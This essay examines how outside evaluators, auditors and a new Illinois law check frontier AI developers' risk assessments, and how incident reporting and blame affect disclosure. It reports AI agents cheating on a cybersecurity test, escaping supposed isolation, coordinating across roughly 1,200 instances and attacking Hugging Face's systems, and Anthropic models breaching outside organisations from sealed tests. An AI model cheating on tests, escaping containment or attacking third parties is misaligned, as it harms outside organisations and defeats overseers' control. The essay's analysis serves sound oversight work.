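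By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, so this process can have serious consequences. But the reviewers OpenAI named all belong to the company or its foundation. They may know what kind of argument their colleagues and superiors would like to accept, and Tetlock's social contingency model predicts that people in that position will tend to conform.

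### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside researchers work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". By October 15, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, but no access to customer data or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

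Most evaluators have fewer rights. Those on the lowest of the company's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was on this tier when it reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. A reader who sees only favorable reviews from this tier can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavorable one.

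UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or end the arrangement, whereas AI companies select their evaluators and take part voluntarily. The same is true of the accord signed at the White House in September, in which several large developers committed to independent outside auditors.

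Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

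Access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check an evaluator's conclusions. For its November report on Anthropic's pace, which was separate from the embedded work, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe its estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason has some force, but readers can't tell how often it applied. By contrast, the redactions in METR's earlier study of four developers mostly hid nothing important to its conclusions, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

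### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From January 1, 2028, each covered developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an audit. In all three states, developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026).

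The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any developer that needs an audit. A bad audit might cost a developer more than the fine by alarming customers, insurers or investors.

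Developers write the frameworks they have to follow. If one developer promises to test for a danger every week and another promises to test once a year, the second will find it easier to comply. An audit of compliance could therefore discourage ambitious promises unless someone also judges whether the framework is good enough.

### Incidents as partial outcomes

In addition to judging process, evaluators can test some of an assessor's assumptions without waiting for a catastrophe. They can look at smaller, more common failures, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment.

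An evaluator usually learns more from a failure than from a year without one. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a serious escape this year at 2% and another puts it at 20%, and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely to be right. If no escape happens, the chance that the first is right rises only to 55%. If one happens, the chance that the second is right rises to 91%. The first assessor may still have reasoned well from what she knew, so the evaluator should find out which assumption failed before criticizing her.

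In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

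These findings contradicted several assumptions that could have supported a favorable assessment. The test environment did not contain the agents, the agents were not isolated from each other, and OpenAI did not quickly notice what they were doing. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on containment alone.

The breach had larger consequences than any published review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company also extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity, which adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored activity requires, and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI made these changes also in response to early evidence that its next model might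 have dangerous hacking abilities.

A company may learn less from an incident if it settles too quickly on a convenient cause. Anthropic's models got into outside organizations' systems from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The company told Congress that the incidents were best explained by misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, according to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi). A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked someone. People who have already vouched for a model may prefer to blame misconfiguration, as research on defensive bolstering would predict.

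Counting incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects nine of them, while another has 30 and detects six. The second will look safer because it misses most of its incidents. OpenAI warned that the six incidents it disclosed in September did not show how often its models misbehave. An evaluator who punishes companies for the number of incidents they report gives them a reason to look for incidents less carefully.

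### Does blame discourage disclosure?

AI companies have often been slow to report their failures. OpenAI's September disclosures included an incident from October 2025, and Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Fear of blame, the time needed to investigate, or the lack of any rule about what to report could explain the delays.

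Aviation offers some evidence that blame matters. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most incidents had probably gone unreported before, since controllers are unlikely to have suddenly made 60 times as many mistakes. However, the law also made it an offense not to report, so the increase can't be credited to the removal of punishment alone. More reports also don't prove that flying became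 safer, but they give investigators a chance to fix problems they might otherwise have missed.

The comparison with AI fits employees better than companies. An engineer who admits that she set up a test wrongly is in much the same position as a controller who let two aircraft get too close. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag an incident under OpenAI's new framework and ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

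A company decides how much to spend on safety, and it profits from releasing a model early. If it never faced consequences for an incident it reported, it would have less reason to prevent the next one. Regulators could protect the individuals who report mistakes and still penalize companies that hide incidents or ignore repeated warnings. From 2027, the Illinois law will take part of this approach by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them and fining those that don't.

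However, a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can reward the company for not finding out. Regulators would need to check how well a company looks for incidents as well as how quickly it reports them.

### The risk that audits become a ritual

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without giving them much knowledge. Good performance is hard to observe, so auditors check whether an organization has a system for controlling its own performance. The organization then puts effort into making that system easy to audit, which improves its records but may not improve the work they describe.

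Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was meant to identify this kind of danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. That long record made the review of process less careful, even though the process review was meant to find dangers the record did not show.

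Still, auditing plans is often better than the alternative. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require firms to analyze their own hazards and plan how to control them, instead of prescribing equipment or setting a limit on harm. They argued that such rules make sense when firms differ too much for one set of instructions and regulators can't easily measure the results. Both conditions seem to apply to catastrophic risks from AI.

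Later studies found that rules of this kind can work. Bennear (2007) found that American factories cut their releases of toxic chemicals more in states that required them to plan how to reduce pollution than in states that did not. Factories reported their own releases, so some of the difference could reflect how they measured the chemicals.

A 2012 study of workplace safety in California by the research organization RAND suggests that producing a written safety plan does little by itself to prevent injuries. The state requires employers to have an injury prevention program. Injuries fell by more than 20% over two years at firms that inspectors had cited for failing to carry out specific duties, such as training workers or investigating accidents. Firms cited only for lacking a proper written program showed no such improvement. This wasn't an experiment, and the firms may have differed in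 other ways.

In both cases, researchers could measure the harm, whether pollution or injuries. Nobody can count AI catastrophes to find out whether audits prevent them, but auditors can still test whether particular safeguards work. OpenAI already directs teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its test environments. An outside auditor could stage an escape without warning the staff and measure how long they take to notice. If the company promises an alert within 30 minutes and none comes for two days, the auditor has found a failure that a review of the company's documents would not reveal.
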